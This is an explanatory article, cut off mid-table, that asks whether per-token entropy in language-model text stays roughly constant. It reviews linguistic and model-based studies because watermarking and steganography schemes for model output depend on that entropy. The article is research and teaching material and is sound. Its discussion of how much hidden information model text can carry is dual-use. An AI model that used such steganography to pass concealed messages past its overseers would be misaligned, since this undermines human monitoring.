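# Is the per-token entropy of language-model text roughly constant? The evidence, the tests and what watermarking and steganography need

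## What per-token entropy is, and five things "roughly constant" can mean

A language model is a program that reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. At every step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. Entropy, as Claude Shannon defined it in 1948, measures in bits how uncertain that choice is. It is zero when only one token is possible, one bit when two tokens are equally likely, and higher as more tokens become plausible. Per-token entropy is the entropy at each step in a text.

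Some cryptographers need to know whether per-token entropy stays roughly constant because they hide signals in text that a model writes. The signal may be a watermark, which lets the holder of a secret key recognise the model's output later, or a whole message, in which case the practice is called steganography. Both are encoded in the random choices among tokens, so a stretch of text with no real choices can't carry either.

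The question comes from *Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024), a steganography paper published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*. Its guarantee requires entropy to be somewhat uniform along the response. Zamir cites linguistic studies concluding that entropy per word is usually constant throughout a text, and infers that the same will hold for a model's responses. However, the linguists studied natural language and used "constant" in a particular sense.

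### From probabilities to bits

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a language model as a deterministic function that always gives the same list of next-token probabilities for the same prompt and preceding tokens. The randomness comes from the sampling software, which draws one token from that list and adds it to the text. The model then computes a new list, and the process repeats until the software draws a special end marker.

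The surprisal of a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

surprisal(x) = −log₂ p(x)

A token with probability 1/2 carries one bit, a token with probability 1/1,024 carries ten, and a token with probability 1 carries none. Cryptographers call this number empirical entropy. Physicists often call it code length, because an ideal compression code built from the model's probabilities would use that many bits for the token.

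Suppose someone asks a model for a line of news and gets "The storm reached Lisbon at noon." With invented probabilities, the seven tokens might look like this:

| Token | The | storm | reached | Lisbon | at | noon | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Surprisal (bits) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the seven probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums. The total surprisal is therefore 1 + 4 + 3 + 6 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 21 bits, or about one chance in two million. This is the chain rule, and it also applies to part of a text. The surprisal of "Lisbon at noon", given everything before it, is 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 bits. What comes before includes the prompt, so someone who has only the finished text, as a watermark detector usually does, cannot in general compute these numbers.

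Next-token entropy describes the position, whichever token ends up filling it. It is the average surprisal over all the tokens the model could have chosen there, each weighted by its probability:

H = Σ p(x) × (−log₂ p(x))

Suppose that after "The storm reached" the model gives "the" a probability of 1/2, "land" 1/4, "us" 1/8, "its" 1/16, and four city names, including "Lisbon", 1/64 each. The entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 2 bits. The surprisal of "Lisbon" is 6 bits and that of "the" is 1 bit, but the mean over many draws from this list is about 2 bits. Next-token entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely. GPT-4 has 100,277 tokens, as Christ and colleagues note, so its maximum is just under 17 bits. Surprisal has no maximum, because a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

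Entropy is average surprisal, but the surprisal of a single token or a whole text can be far from that average. Christ and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that ends its response immediately 99 times in 100 and otherwise prints 10,000 random binary digits. Its entropy is slightly over 100 bits, but 99 responses in 100 carry about 0.014 bits and the remaining one carries about 10,007. Because almost every output is useless for hiding anything, Christ and colleagues state their guarantees in terms of the surprisal of the text actually generated.

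Entropy is still the natural way to compare prompts. Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, contrast the factual question "Where is Mount Whitney?" with a request for a dreamy haiku about a Californian trail, which leaves the model far more freedom. They define the entropy of a whole response as the sum of the next-token entropies at each position, averaged over the preceding text the model might have written. They estimate it by sampling four responses per prompt and summing the average entropies over the first 100 tokens.

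### Text that people wrote and text that the model sampled

In the examples so far, the same model produced and scored the text. Much of the published evidence instead uses text written by people, which researchers run through a model to get the probability of each successive token. The calculation is the same, but the result means something different.

Write p for whatever process produces human text, and q for the model. The average surprisal of human text under the model is the cross-entropy, and *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard way to split it:

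H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first term is the entropy of the human text. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits caused by the model's errors, and it is never negative. A model's average surprisal on human text is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of that text. If average surprisal rises towards the end of a document, the writing may have become less predictable, or the model may be worse at predicting endings.

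Researchers often report cross-entropy as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. The storm sentence averages 21/7 = 3 bits, so its perplexity is 8, the same as if each token had been picked from eight equally likely ones.

Entropy rate is the corresponding quantity for a source in the long run, the limit of total entropy divided by length:

h = lim H(X₁, …, Xₙ) / n, as n grows without end

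An entropy rate is a single number for the whole source, so it cannot be even or uneven along a text. It is also a limit that nobody can observe. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) scored short passages from long books and scientific documents while giving four models more and more of the preceding text. The average surprisal kept falling over twelve doublings of the context, with no sign of levelling off.

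The text being scored can be human-written or sampled from a model, and at each position we can compute both the surprisal of the actual token and the next-token entropy. These two numbers agree on average, by definition, when the text is sampled from the model's own probabilities, but they can differ on human text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports both for four models on human text. At long contexts, the averages agreed closely for three of the models, but the entropy of the fourth, Qwen3 8B, was systematically below the surprisal, which means its predictions were overconfident on that text.

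The bigger mistake is to draw conclusions about sampled text from measurements of human text, because the two can differ widely. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human web text, or about 4.6 bits per step. The equivalent figure on its own long outputs was 61.2, or about 5.9 bits per step.

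Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model calibrated when the two averages match, and they plotted both along the length of a text for newer and much larger models. The curve for human text was flat or fell slightly, while the curve for the models' own text rose. These were base models, trained only to predict text, and sampled at their unmodified probabilities. Further training to follow instructions lowered the entropy, as did reducing the temperature, a setting that shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Any claim about the entropy of a model's text therefore needs to specify the model, its training and the sampling settings. A flat curve for human writing does not show that the curve for a model's own output is flat.

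### Five readings of "roughly constant"

The surprisals of a text's tokens, in order, are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. Calling them "roughly constant" could mean any of the following.

- (a) The average over many texts is the same at every position. Collect a thousand texts, average their tenth tokens, then average their five-hundredth tokens, and the two results agree. Entropy rate constancy, the linguists' claim about documents, is a claim of this type.
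- (b) Surprisal varies little within one text. Every token is close to that text's own mean.
- (c) Total surprisal grows in proportion to length. A text of n tokens carries about c × n bits, with the same positive c for short texts and long ones.
- (d) Every long enough window, meaning a run of consecutive tokens inside one text, holds at least some minimum amount. The minimum may grow with the window. Zamir's condition is of this type, with a minimum that grows a little faster than the square root of the window's length.
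- (e) In every long enough window, a fixed share of the tokens each carry some minimum amount. For instance, at least one token in ten carries a bit or more.

Readings (a) and (b) are about sameness, while (d) and (e) only set floors and do not mind if a text goes far above them. Some invented collections of texts pull the five apart:

| Collection | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) | (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
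| Half the texts carry 4 bits per token in their first half and none in their second; the others do the reverse | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Half the texts carry 4 bits at every token; the others carry none at all | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Tokens alternate between 0 and 4 bits; half the texts start with 0, half with 4 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Every text falls from 6 bits per token towards a floor of 2 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
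| One token in every 1,000 carries 10 bits and the rest carry none, with a random starting point in each text | yes | no | yes | yes | barely |

The collection in the top row shows most clearly that an average can be flat even when individual texts are uneven. At any position, half the texts carry 4 bits and half carry 0, so the usual method of averaging over a corpus gives 2 bits at every position. Half of every text carries no entropy, but comparing the texts' totals wouldn't reveal this either, because each text averages exactly 2 bits per token.

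Real text is less extreme than this, but averages still hide much of its variation. Lufkin and colleagues report that average surprisal declines smoothly with added context, but that surprisal differs between documents, and between passages, by many times the effect of added context on any one passage. Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context grew, an increasing fraction of positions in human text had next-token entropy close to zero, which the slow drift of the average does not show.

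A level average is also easy to produce. *The placement of the head that maximizes predictability* (2017) points out that scrambling the words of a real text produces one that satisfies constant entropy rate. Once the order is random, the earlier words hardly help to predict the next, so the average stays about level throughout the text.

### Which readings imply which

If each text holds steady at its own level, the average over texts is the same at every position. *Constant conditional entropy and related hypotheses* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, Dębowski and Moscoso del Prado Martín, 2013) proves the exact version of this and shows that the converse fails. Its counterexample is a two-word text in which each word is chosen independently from two options, with probabilities 2/5 and 3/5. The entropy is the same at both positions, so (a) holds, but a text that takes the less likely option first and the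 more likely one second carries 1.32 bits at the first word and 0.74 at the second.

The proof assumes that all texts have the same length, but lengths vary in a real corpus. Short texts drop out of the average at later positions. If they have higher per-token entropy than long texts, the curve will slope downwards even if entropy is constant within every text.

However, an even text can have any level of entropy. A text with zero bits at every token is perfectly even, so (b) holds in the table's second row while (c), (d) and (e) fail. The same row shows that (a) gives (c) only on average, because the collection averages 2 bits per token but no text in it does. (b) implies the last three readings only if we add that every text's level is above some positive number. With that addition, (b) is the strongest of the five. The storm sentence, whose tokens range from 1 to 6 bits, suggests that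 it is also the least believable.

The falling collection matters because it resembles what many researchers think human language does. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues argue that the entropy of the nth element, given all the earlier ones, behaves roughly like

C × n^(α−1) + h

where α is about 1/2 and h is a small positive floor. To see what this does to totals, take α = 1/2, C = 4 and h = 2. The first token then carries 6 bits, the hundredth 2.4, and the ten-thousandth 2.04. Reading (a) is plainly false. Adding up the tokens gives a total of about 2C√n + hn, or 280 bits after 100 tokens and 20,800 after 10,000. Per token that is 2.8 and then 2.08, so the total gets closer and closer to strict proportion as the text grows, and (c) holds. If every text follows the curve, no token carries less than 2 bits, so (d) and (e) hold too.

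The result depends heavily on the floor, h. With h = 0, the same formula gives about 800 bits after 10,000 tokens and only 8,000 after a million, because the total now grows with the square root of the length. Researchers have long disputed whether human language has a floor. The German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg reanalysed Shannon's guessing experiments in 1990 and argued that the rate falls to zero. *Regular Hilberg Processes* (2015) argues that the evidence overwhelmingly favours a positive rate, about 1 bit per character. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues also prefer a positive floor, since a rate of zero would mean that human language becomes fully predictable in the limit. Newer measurements have not settled the dispute. Scheibner and colleagues followed the decline to about 10,000 characters and consider their data for general web text consistent with a limit of zero, though poetry seemed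 to level off. All of this concerns human text, and a model's own output could have a floor or lack one whichever side is right.

A flat average doesn't guarantee (d), and (d) doesn't require one. The top row has a flat average but lacks full windows, and the falling collection has full windows even though its average isn't flat. Zamir cites a claim about (a) in human text to support something like (d) in sampled text. Even fully confirming the linguists' claim would therefore not establish what the method needs, and refuting it would not show that the method fails.

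Of the two floors, (e) is stricter. If one token in ten carries at least a bit, a window of 1,000 tokens holds at least 100 bits, so (e) implies (d). Conversely, (d) implies that some share of tokens is above zero, because a window that meets its minimum must contain at least one such token, but that share can be too small to be useful. In the table's last row, a form letter has one random reference code in every 1,000 tokens. Each 1,000-token window holds its 10 bits, but a single token supplies all of them. Zamir raises this danger for a whole response, where one very improbable token could account for all of the surprisal. A minimum for every window limits the problem to individual windows but doesn't remove it.

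An average guarantees more if the entropy at each position is capped. Suppose every long window averages at least 1 bit of next-token entropy per position, and no position can exceed GPT-4's ceiling of 16.6 bits. Then at least about 3 percent of the positions must have half a bit or more, since otherwise the total would be too low, but this is still far less than one position in ten.

How much this matters depends on what happens to the text afterwards. If nobody alters it, a few high-entropy tokens may be enough. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) want a watermark that survives when someone replaces or deletes a constant fraction of the text at random. If only one token per thousand carries the signal, no nearby token can make up for an edit to that one. For such a scheme, there is therefore reason to require (e), that many tokens in every part of the text each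 carry some entropy.

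## Is entropy constant across human documents?

Linguists have claimed that reading (a) holds for whole documents, meaning that the average over many texts is the same at every position. Genzel and Charniak proposed this in *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* in 2002, when no model was good enough to test it directly. Later measurements mostly go against it. In human documents, surprisal drops steeply over the opening words, then levels off, falls slowly or fluctuates, depending on the corpus and the model.

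### Why later sentences should look harder

In information theory, a noisy channel, such as a crackling phone line, can reliably carry only so many bits per second, and sending at a constant rate uses it most efficiently. Genzel and Charniak reason that if people try to communicate as efficiently as they can, they must keep to a constant rate too. Speakers can do this by taking longer over unexpected words, and Genzel and Charniak cite a 1999 study by Matthew Aylett as evidence that speakers do. A written word has no duration, so writers have to do it through their choice of words.

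What should stay constant is the entropy of the next word for someone who has produced all the words so far. Genzel and Charniak couldn't measure this. They would have needed a model of how whole paragraphs affect the next word, and in 2002 there was no good one. So they split the preceding text in two. The local context, L, is the part of the current sentence already written, and the wider context, C, is all the earlier sentences. For the next word X, the definition of mutual information gives

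H(X | C, L) = H(X | L) − I(X ; C | L)

The left side is the entropy of the next word given everything before it. The first term on the right is its entropy given only the preceding words in the current sentence. The last term is the number of bits of information that the earlier sentences add about the next word.

For the fifth word of every sentence, L always contains four words, while C grows from nothing in the first sentence to hundreds of words by the twentieth. C should therefore supply more and more information about the word. If the left side is constant, H(X | L) has to rise by the same amount, so later sentences taken out of context should be harder to predict than earlier ones. Researchers can test this even with a model that has no memory of earlier sentences.

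### What Genzel and Charniak measured

They estimated the out-of-context entropy in three ways. The first used an n-gram model, which in this case predicted each word from the three words before it. They trained it on most of the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, and tested it on the rest, averaging the estimates over all the first sentences, then all the second sentences, and so on. The second used a statistical parser, which predicts each word from the words above it in the sentence's grammatical tree. Its estimates were lower, and so closer to the true entropy, but they also rose with sentence position. Over the first 25 sentences, both sets of estimates lie between about 6.8 and 8.4 bits per word, and the rise is clearest over the first few.

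The third estimator finds the longest run of words from the start of a sentence that also occurs in a reference corpus, and has no probability model. The longer the match, the lower the entropy. With 3 million words of the 1988 *Journal* as the reference and 23 million words from 1987 as the test, the estimates lie between 8 and 9 bits and again rise, except for a sharp dip at the second sentence. Genzel and Charniak think the dip is peculiar to the corpus. In 1.5 percent of the articles, the second sentence opens by saying that the terms of a deal were not disclosed, which is easy to predict.

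Genzel and Charniak also asked why the entropy rises. Later sentences might use rarer words (a lexical cause) or use the same words less predictably (a non-lexical one). Determiners such as "the" and prepositions such as "of" come from a small, fixed set of words used throughout a text, so a purely lexical cause shouldn't affect them. Their entropy rose anyway, which points to a non-lexical cause. To look for a lexical one, Genzel and Charniak added a cache to the n-gram model, so that 10 percent of each word's probability came from how often the word had already appeared in the article. The cache lowered the entropy of nouns considerably and of verbs slightly, but had no effect on determiners and prepositions. They concluded that both causes contribute.

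An n-gram model overestimates entropy, and Genzel and Charniak have to assume that it does so by about the same amount at every position. But few articles in the training data have a twentieth sentence, so the model was trained on far more early sentences than late ones. Some of the measured rise in entropy could come from the model predicting late sentences less accurately. The test data also contain fewer late sentences, and Genzel and Charniak warn that their results for those sentences are less reliable.

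### A prediction that fits three different answers

Even if the rise is entirely real, it doesn't establish constancy. Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, point out that rising out-of-context entropy is necessary for constancy but not sufficient. Everything depends on how many bits the earlier sentences supply, which Genzel and Charniak did not measure. With invented numbers:

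| | Entropy given the sentence alone | Bits supplied by earlier sentences | Entropy given everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Sentence 10, context helps just enough | 7.8 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| Sentence 10, context helps more | 7.8 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Sentence 10, context helps less | 7.8 | 0.3 | 7.5 |

The 2002 experiments measured only the first column of numbers. They rule out one way entropy could fail to be constant, in which context helps prediction more and more while the sentences get no harder to predict on their own. They are equally compatible with entropy that stays level, falls or rises.

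### The direct test

By 2023, models could use hundreds of words of context, so Verma and colleagues estimated the last column directly. They ran each article through GPT-2, recorded the surprisal of every word given everything before it, and averaged over articles at each word position. For comparison, they did the same with a trigram model, which uses only the two previous words and is close to what Genzel and Charniak used.

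They first went back to the Penn Treebank. The trigram curve rose, as in 2002. The GPT-2 curve dropped sharply at the start of articles and then levelled off, though with only 400 test articles it was noisy. For the main experiments they used three larger collections and looked at the first 500 tokens of each article:

- the *New York Times* from 1987 to 2007, with 10,000 test articles
- Common Crawl News, a collection of news from the web, with 10,000 test articles written after GPT-2's training
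- the Arabic newspaper *Al-Ittihad*, with 2,000 test articles and an Arabic version of GPT-2

Before scoring the test articles, they fine-tuned the models, which means training them a little further on other articles from the same collection.

The trigram curve rose in all three corpora. The GPT-2 curve fell sharply at the beginning in all three. After that, it kept falling in the *Times*, but more and more slowly; in Common Crawl News it climbed again and then stayed roughly constant; and in *Al-Ittihad* it rose slowly before turning down. Bigger models gave lower surprisal throughout, but the decline on the *Times* appeared at all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. A small run on 1,000 *Times* articles with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, gave a similar shape.

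Memorisation could account for part of the later decline in the *Times* curve. The *Times* articles are old enough to have been in GPT-2's training data, and a model predicts a memorised article increasingly well once there is enough context to identify it. The Common Crawl articles are too recent to have been in the training data, and their curve flattened. Two collections are too few to confirm this explanation.

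Other parts of the curves depend on how the experimenter prepares the text. Verma and colleagues normally gave the model each article's headline first. When they trained a second model on Common Crawl News without headlines, its surprisal over the opening words was much higher, because a headline reveals much of the first paragraph. The difference had almost disappeared after about 100 words. They attribute the climb near the start of the Common Crawl curve to the headline, which makes the first words unusually easy to predict but helps little with later ones.

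Fine-tuning also makes the most difference at the start of a document. Verma and colleagues suggest that an untuned model needs the first few sentences to identify the type of text, while a fine-tuned model is already adapted to news articles. If so, part of the early fall in estimated entropy under an untuned model comes from identifying the genre. The uneven effect of fine-tuning also supports the worry about the 2002 experiments, since it shows that a model's errors can vary along a document.

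### Rising or falling depends on where the series stops

Verma and colleagues put their numerical trend tests in an appendix, because they don't trust them much. They used the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of positions in a series and counts how often the later value is higher than the earlier one. For the largest GPT-2 models the results were:

| Collection | Trigram | GPT-2, fine-tuned | GPT-2, not fine-tuned |
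|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl News | rising | falling (p = 10⁻⁵) | falling (p = 10⁻¹⁷) |
| *New York Times* | rising | falling (p = 10⁻¹³) | falling (p = 10⁻¹⁰) |
| *Al-Ittihad* | rising | rising (p = 10⁻¹⁴) | falling (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷) |

Every English series had a downward trend under every neural model, though the trend was not always significant. The p-value was 0.4 for the second-largest GPT-2 on Common Crawl News and 0.1 for GPT-3 on the *Times*. The exception was Arabic, where the fine-tuned model gave a significant rise and the untuned one a significant fall on the same newspaper. Fine-tuning lowers the start of a curve most, which tilts the series upwards and may have reversed the sign of the Arabic trend. The Arabic model's original training data also included this collection, which could have affected both results.

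The tiny p-values are less decisive than they look. If a series of 500 positions falls over the first 50 and then has no trend, the pairs involving those first 50 are enough for the test to find a decline with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Verma and colleagues warn that the result also depends heavily on where the series ends, because a very short series is nearly all opening and will fall steeply, while a very long one must eventually level off or rise, since surprisal can't go below zero.

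They also ran GPT-2 over the first 5,000 words of Wikipedia articles. The surprisal curve was noisy and went both up and down, even beyond 1,000 words. But GPT-2 can take in only 1,024 tokens at a time. Past that point it is like an n-gram model with an unusually long memory, so by Genzel and Charniak's own argument its surprisal should eventually rise. A rise there would be evidence about the size of GPT-2's window, not about the entropy given the whole article.

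Verma and colleagues found no clear evidence for constancy, which is weaker than refuting it. If "roughly constant" allows for a steep drop at the start, the Common Crawl curve arguably qualifies. Verma and colleagues also report that Giulianelli and Fernández (2021), using fine-tuned GPT-2 models, interpreted the Penn Treebank as supporting constancy. The conclusion therefore depends on the method, even for the original articles.

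### Would a forgetful reader find it constant?

Verma and colleagues offer a defence of uniform information density, the broader hypothesis behind constancy, which holds that speakers prefer wordings that spread surprisal evenly. GPT-2 has perfect access to every word in its window, but people remember text imperfectly. Under a theory of reading called lossy-context surprisal, readers predict the next word from this imperfect memory. They get less help from earlier sentences than GPT-2 does, so surprisal might stay level for them while it declines for the model. Shain and colleagues (2022) provide some support for this, finding that the smallest GPT-2 predicts human reading times better than larger GPT-2 and GPT-3 models.

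This is a reasonable defence of a theory about people, but nobody has shown that surprisal is constant for readers who forget the right amount. By adjusting how much the reader forgets, one could probably flatten many different surprisal curves.

A cryptographer has to work with the probabilities the model computes from everything in its context. If a sentence 800 words back makes a token nearly certain, that token can carry almost no hidden information, even if a human reader has long forgotten the sentence.

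### Hilberg's conjecture

A separate objection, older than any of these models, comes from Claude Shannon's guessing game, published in 1951, in which a person saw a passage of English and guessed the next letter until she got it right. According to Manin's 2006 paper on the predictability of words in context, Shannon took random passages from a biography of Jefferson and used the number of guesses to estimate the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The results also suggested that the entropy falls as the guesser sees more of the preceding text, though Shannon thought it levelled off at around 100 characters.

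Hilberg replotted these data with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points lay close to a straight line, as they would for a power law, with a slope of about −1/2. Hilberg conjectured that this continues indefinitely, so that the entropy of the nth character is about C/√n, the previous section's formula without the floor. The entropy of the next character would then halve every time the context became four times as long. Entropy rate constancy would make the line horizontal.

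Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues use this conflict to argue against constancy. They reject the explanation that the fall in Shannon's data is only estimation error, because estimates of this kind err upwards, as a model's surprisal on human text does. If the true entropy had stayed at its initial value, the estimates would be well below it, so the error would have to be negative, which it generally can't be. The error would also have to decrease steadily as the context grew, but lack of data usually makes estimates worse for long contexts.

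They support this with estimates of total entropy. If entropy per character were constant, the total for n characters would be n times the entropy of the first. Estimates from an English novel, other languages and other units of text grow more slowly than that.

The argument has a gap, though, because Genzel and Charniak average over whole sentences and compare one sentence with the next. Shannon's 100 characters are about twenty words, roughly the length of one newspaper sentence, and his passages came from random places in a book. A fall in entropy over that distance can fit inside Genzel and Charniak's first data point. A fall that started at the beginning of the document and continued for pages would count against them.

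Hilberg asked how entropy changes as a predictor sees more of the text before a given point, while Genzel and Charniak asked how it changes as the document goes on. If every stretch of a document had the same statistics, these would be the same question. Entropy would then fall through the document unless the extra context were useless, because extra context can't raise average entropy. For entropy to stay constant when context does help, writers have to make later passages harder to predict by exactly as much as the context makes them easier. The rising n-gram curves suggest that writers do make later passages harder, but there is no evidence that the two effects cancel.

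Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They suggest that constancy may be one of several pressures on language, with another force working against it, and that explanations based on constancy alone are incomplete.

### Longer contexts and newer models

Scheibner and colleagues came closest to repeating the direct test with newer models. They used OLMo 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and a small model they trained themselves. They set out to answer Hilberg's question, but one of their experiments comes close to answering Genzel and Charniak's. They took 30,000 long texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, and started scoring within the first 100 characters of each, so context length is almost the same as position in the document. They also left out every text shorter than 4,096 tokens, so short texts dropping out can't change the shape of the curve.

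Surprisal fell over about the first 10,000 characters, some 2,000 tokens, in all four models. Beyond the first 1,000 characters, the results from three of the four agreed almost perfectly. This is better evidence against strict constancy than the GPT-2 experiments because the tests used longer stretches of text and stronger models. But they covered only long web pages, and the decline at this range is slow.

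Entropy seems to keep falling well past Shannon's plateau, as Hilberg conjectured, but much more slowly than his law predicts. Between 100 and 10,000 characters, the law's C/√n would fall to a tenth of its value, taking Shannon's 0.6 to 1.3 bits down to about 0.1. Scheibner and colleagues say that the measured decay is far more gradual than short contexts would suggest.

The decline could be a product of the models. Memorisation is again a possibility, since C4 consists of the kind of web text that models train on. Scheibner and colleagues checked this without a model, by counting how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance in the raw text and computing how much information one character gives about the other. The information is tiny, but in C4 it is still detectable thousands of characters apart, and it falls off roughly as the distance to the power −0.12. In English Wikipedia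 it is smaller and seems to drop more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters, which is consistent with the slower decline of surprisal there. The long-range structure is therefore in the text, although these correlations alone don't show that distant characters directly affect each other.

Weak models can make a surprisal curve look flatter than it should. The small model had at least a hundred times less training data than the others, and its surprisal fell more slowly at long contexts. Scheibner and colleagues found that during training it learned to use short contexts quickly and was still slowly improving on long ones. A GPT-2 curve may level off partly because the 2019 model failed to use information from several hundred words back.

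Surprisal also varies with the kind of text. The poems, whose curve seemed to level off, had much higher surprisal than web pages or Wikipedia. Scheibner and colleagues can't tell whether these differences come from poetry itself or from how much poetry was in the models' training data.

### Why it keeps falling, and what that does to the total

One explanation is that a predictor keeps gaining information about the sort of text it is processing. Each paragraph adds a little about the subject, the author's habits and the conventions in force, which slowly improves predictions even if no single word depends on another word pages away. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) develops a version of this idea for artificial languages with randomly generated grammars. It assumes that, at long contexts, the remaining decline comes mostly from uncertainty about which grammar is in effect.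 Its formula fits published surprisal curves for natural language very well over a wide range of context lengths. A good fit to a smooth, slowly falling curve isn't strong evidence for one mechanism, since other formulas could probably fit it too. Scheibner and colleagues mention a similar idea and note a drawback, which is that without a plateau, the entropy would be less than half a bit per character even for a predictor with complete information about the type of text.

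*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) treats a story as a tree, in which the whole text splits into a few coherent chunks and each chunk splits again, down to single tokens. If every way of splitting a chunk into at most four parts is equally likely, the tree's entropy per token settles at about 2.5 nats as the story gets longer. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The paper compares this with the surprisal of 925 Reddit stories under Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A straight line fitted to total surprisal against length across the stories has a slope of 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token.

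The close match between 2.5 and 2.56 depends on the choice of four parts, which fits fiction best. The best-fitting number of parts and the entropy are both lower for children's stories and higher for poetry.

For cryptography, the straight line is the more useful result. It supports reading (c), that total surprisal grows in proportion to length, at least for stories between about 100 and 2,500 tokens. It doesn't support constancy along each story, because a slow decline in surprisal per token would still give a nearly straight line. For example, the falling curve from the previous section, 4/√n + 2 bits at token n, totals 280 bits after 100 tokens and 5,400 after 2,500. A straight line between those two points passes through 2,200 bits at 1,000 tokens, where the true total is about 2,253. The difference is a little over 2 percent, too small to notice given how much the totals of individual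 stories vary.

Zamir infers from the linguistics research that the surprisal of a model's response should grow linearly with its length and be spread roughly uniformly among the tokens. Zhong and colleagues' result supports something like the first claim for human text. Neither their work nor Genzel and Charniak's provides evidence for the second, because both average or sum over many tokens.

The entropy of a human document is also hard to define. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) argues that entropy is a property of a probability distribution, not of a single text, and that nobody can say which distribution is the correct one for human language. Cryptographers don't have this difficulty with text that a model generates, because the model computed the exact distribution the text came from. For them, measuring the entropy of the model's output directly is easier and more reliable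 than inferring it from human writing.

### Two citations about something else

Zamir cites two other linguistic works alongside Genzel and Charniak. At least one of them concerns a different quantity with the same name, the entropy of word frequencies. To compute it, count how often each word occurs in a text, divide by the total to get a frequency f(w), and take

H = Σ f(w) × (−log₂ f(w))

Word-frequency entropy does not depend on word order. A text that repeats "tick tock" for a thousand words has a word-frequency entropy of 1 bit, because each of the two words makes up half of it. But after the first few words, the next word is almost certain, so its entropy given the context is practically zero. Shuffling a text does not change its word-frequency entropy, but makes the text far harder to predict.

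Shi and Lei (2020, dated 2022 by Zamir) used entropy in this sense, as a measure of lexical richness, or how varied a text's vocabulary is. They found that it rises quickly as a text gets longer and stabilises at around 1,000 tokens. The rise is partly arithmetic, because a sample of 100 tokens can't have a word-frequency entropy above log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, even if every word is different, while 1,000 tokens allow almost 10. The estimate of lexical richness stabilises, but this doesn't show that the second thousand tokens are as hard to predict as the first.

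The remaining citation, *Entropy in different text types* (Chen, Liu and Altmann, 2017), also comes from quantitative linguistics, where "entropy" often means word-frequency entropy. Judging by its title, it compares kinds of text rather than testing whether entropy stays constant within a single text. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) reports a regular relation between word-frequency entropy and the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words), which shows how closely this entropy is tied to vocabulary.

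*Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) describes a study of 7,077 texts in several languages. Word-frequency entropy averaged 8.9 bits per word, while entropy that takes word order into account averaged 5.3. Using the first figure to calculate how much hidden data a text can hold would overestimate the amount by about two thirds.

Word frequencies give some information about how predictable a text is. *The Entropy of Words*, which covers more than 1,000 languages, found a linear relationship between word-frequency entropy and entropy rate that is strong enough to predict the second from the first. A text with a more varied vocabulary therefore tends to be less predictable overall. But this relationship compares whole texts, and word counts for a whole document can't show whether its entropy is spread evenly or is almost entirely in the first page.

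## Do people spread information evenly within sentences and conversations?

Averages over whole documents reveal little about how surprisal changes from one word to the next, which is the main subject of the uniform information density (UID) hypothesis. UID predicts that when people can word the same message in several ways, they tend to choose wording that spreads surprisal more evenly, other things being equal. Of the five readings of "roughly constant", this is closest to (b), that surprisal varies little within one text, though UID describes only a tendency.

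August and Gertraud Fenk raised the idea in 1980, in a German paper that asked whether constancy in short-term memory goes with constancy in the flow of information. In 2004 Matthew Aylett and Alice Turk proposed a version for speech, the smooth signal redundancy hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, speakers shorten syllables that listeners can easily predict and lengthen the others. *Paradigmatic and syntagmatic effects of information status on prosodic prominence* reports their finding that the length of an English syllable depends on the word's frequency, the syllable's probability given the preceding ones, and whether the speaker has already mentioned what the word refers to. *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction* (Levy and Jaeger, 2007) extended the idea from sounds to grammar, and Jaeger gave uniform information density (UID) its usual general wording in 2010.

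### Why an even spread might save effort

One argument for UID is about the work of understanding a sentence. Psychologists often measure this work by reading time, and a well-supported theory holds that the effort a word takes is proportional to its surprisal. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis*, point out an odd consequence. If effort is proportional to surprisal, a message of 12 bits takes the same effort however the speaker distributes those bits, so evenness brings no gain. To get a preference for evenness, effort has to grow faster than surprisal. They write this as

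effort = Σ sᵢᵏ + c × N

where sᵢ is the surprisal of word i, N is the number of words, c is a fixed cost per word, and k is greater than 1. The table leaves out the cost per word and compares two ways of spreading 12 bits over four words:

| Surprisals (bits) | k = 1 | k = 1.25 | k = 2 |
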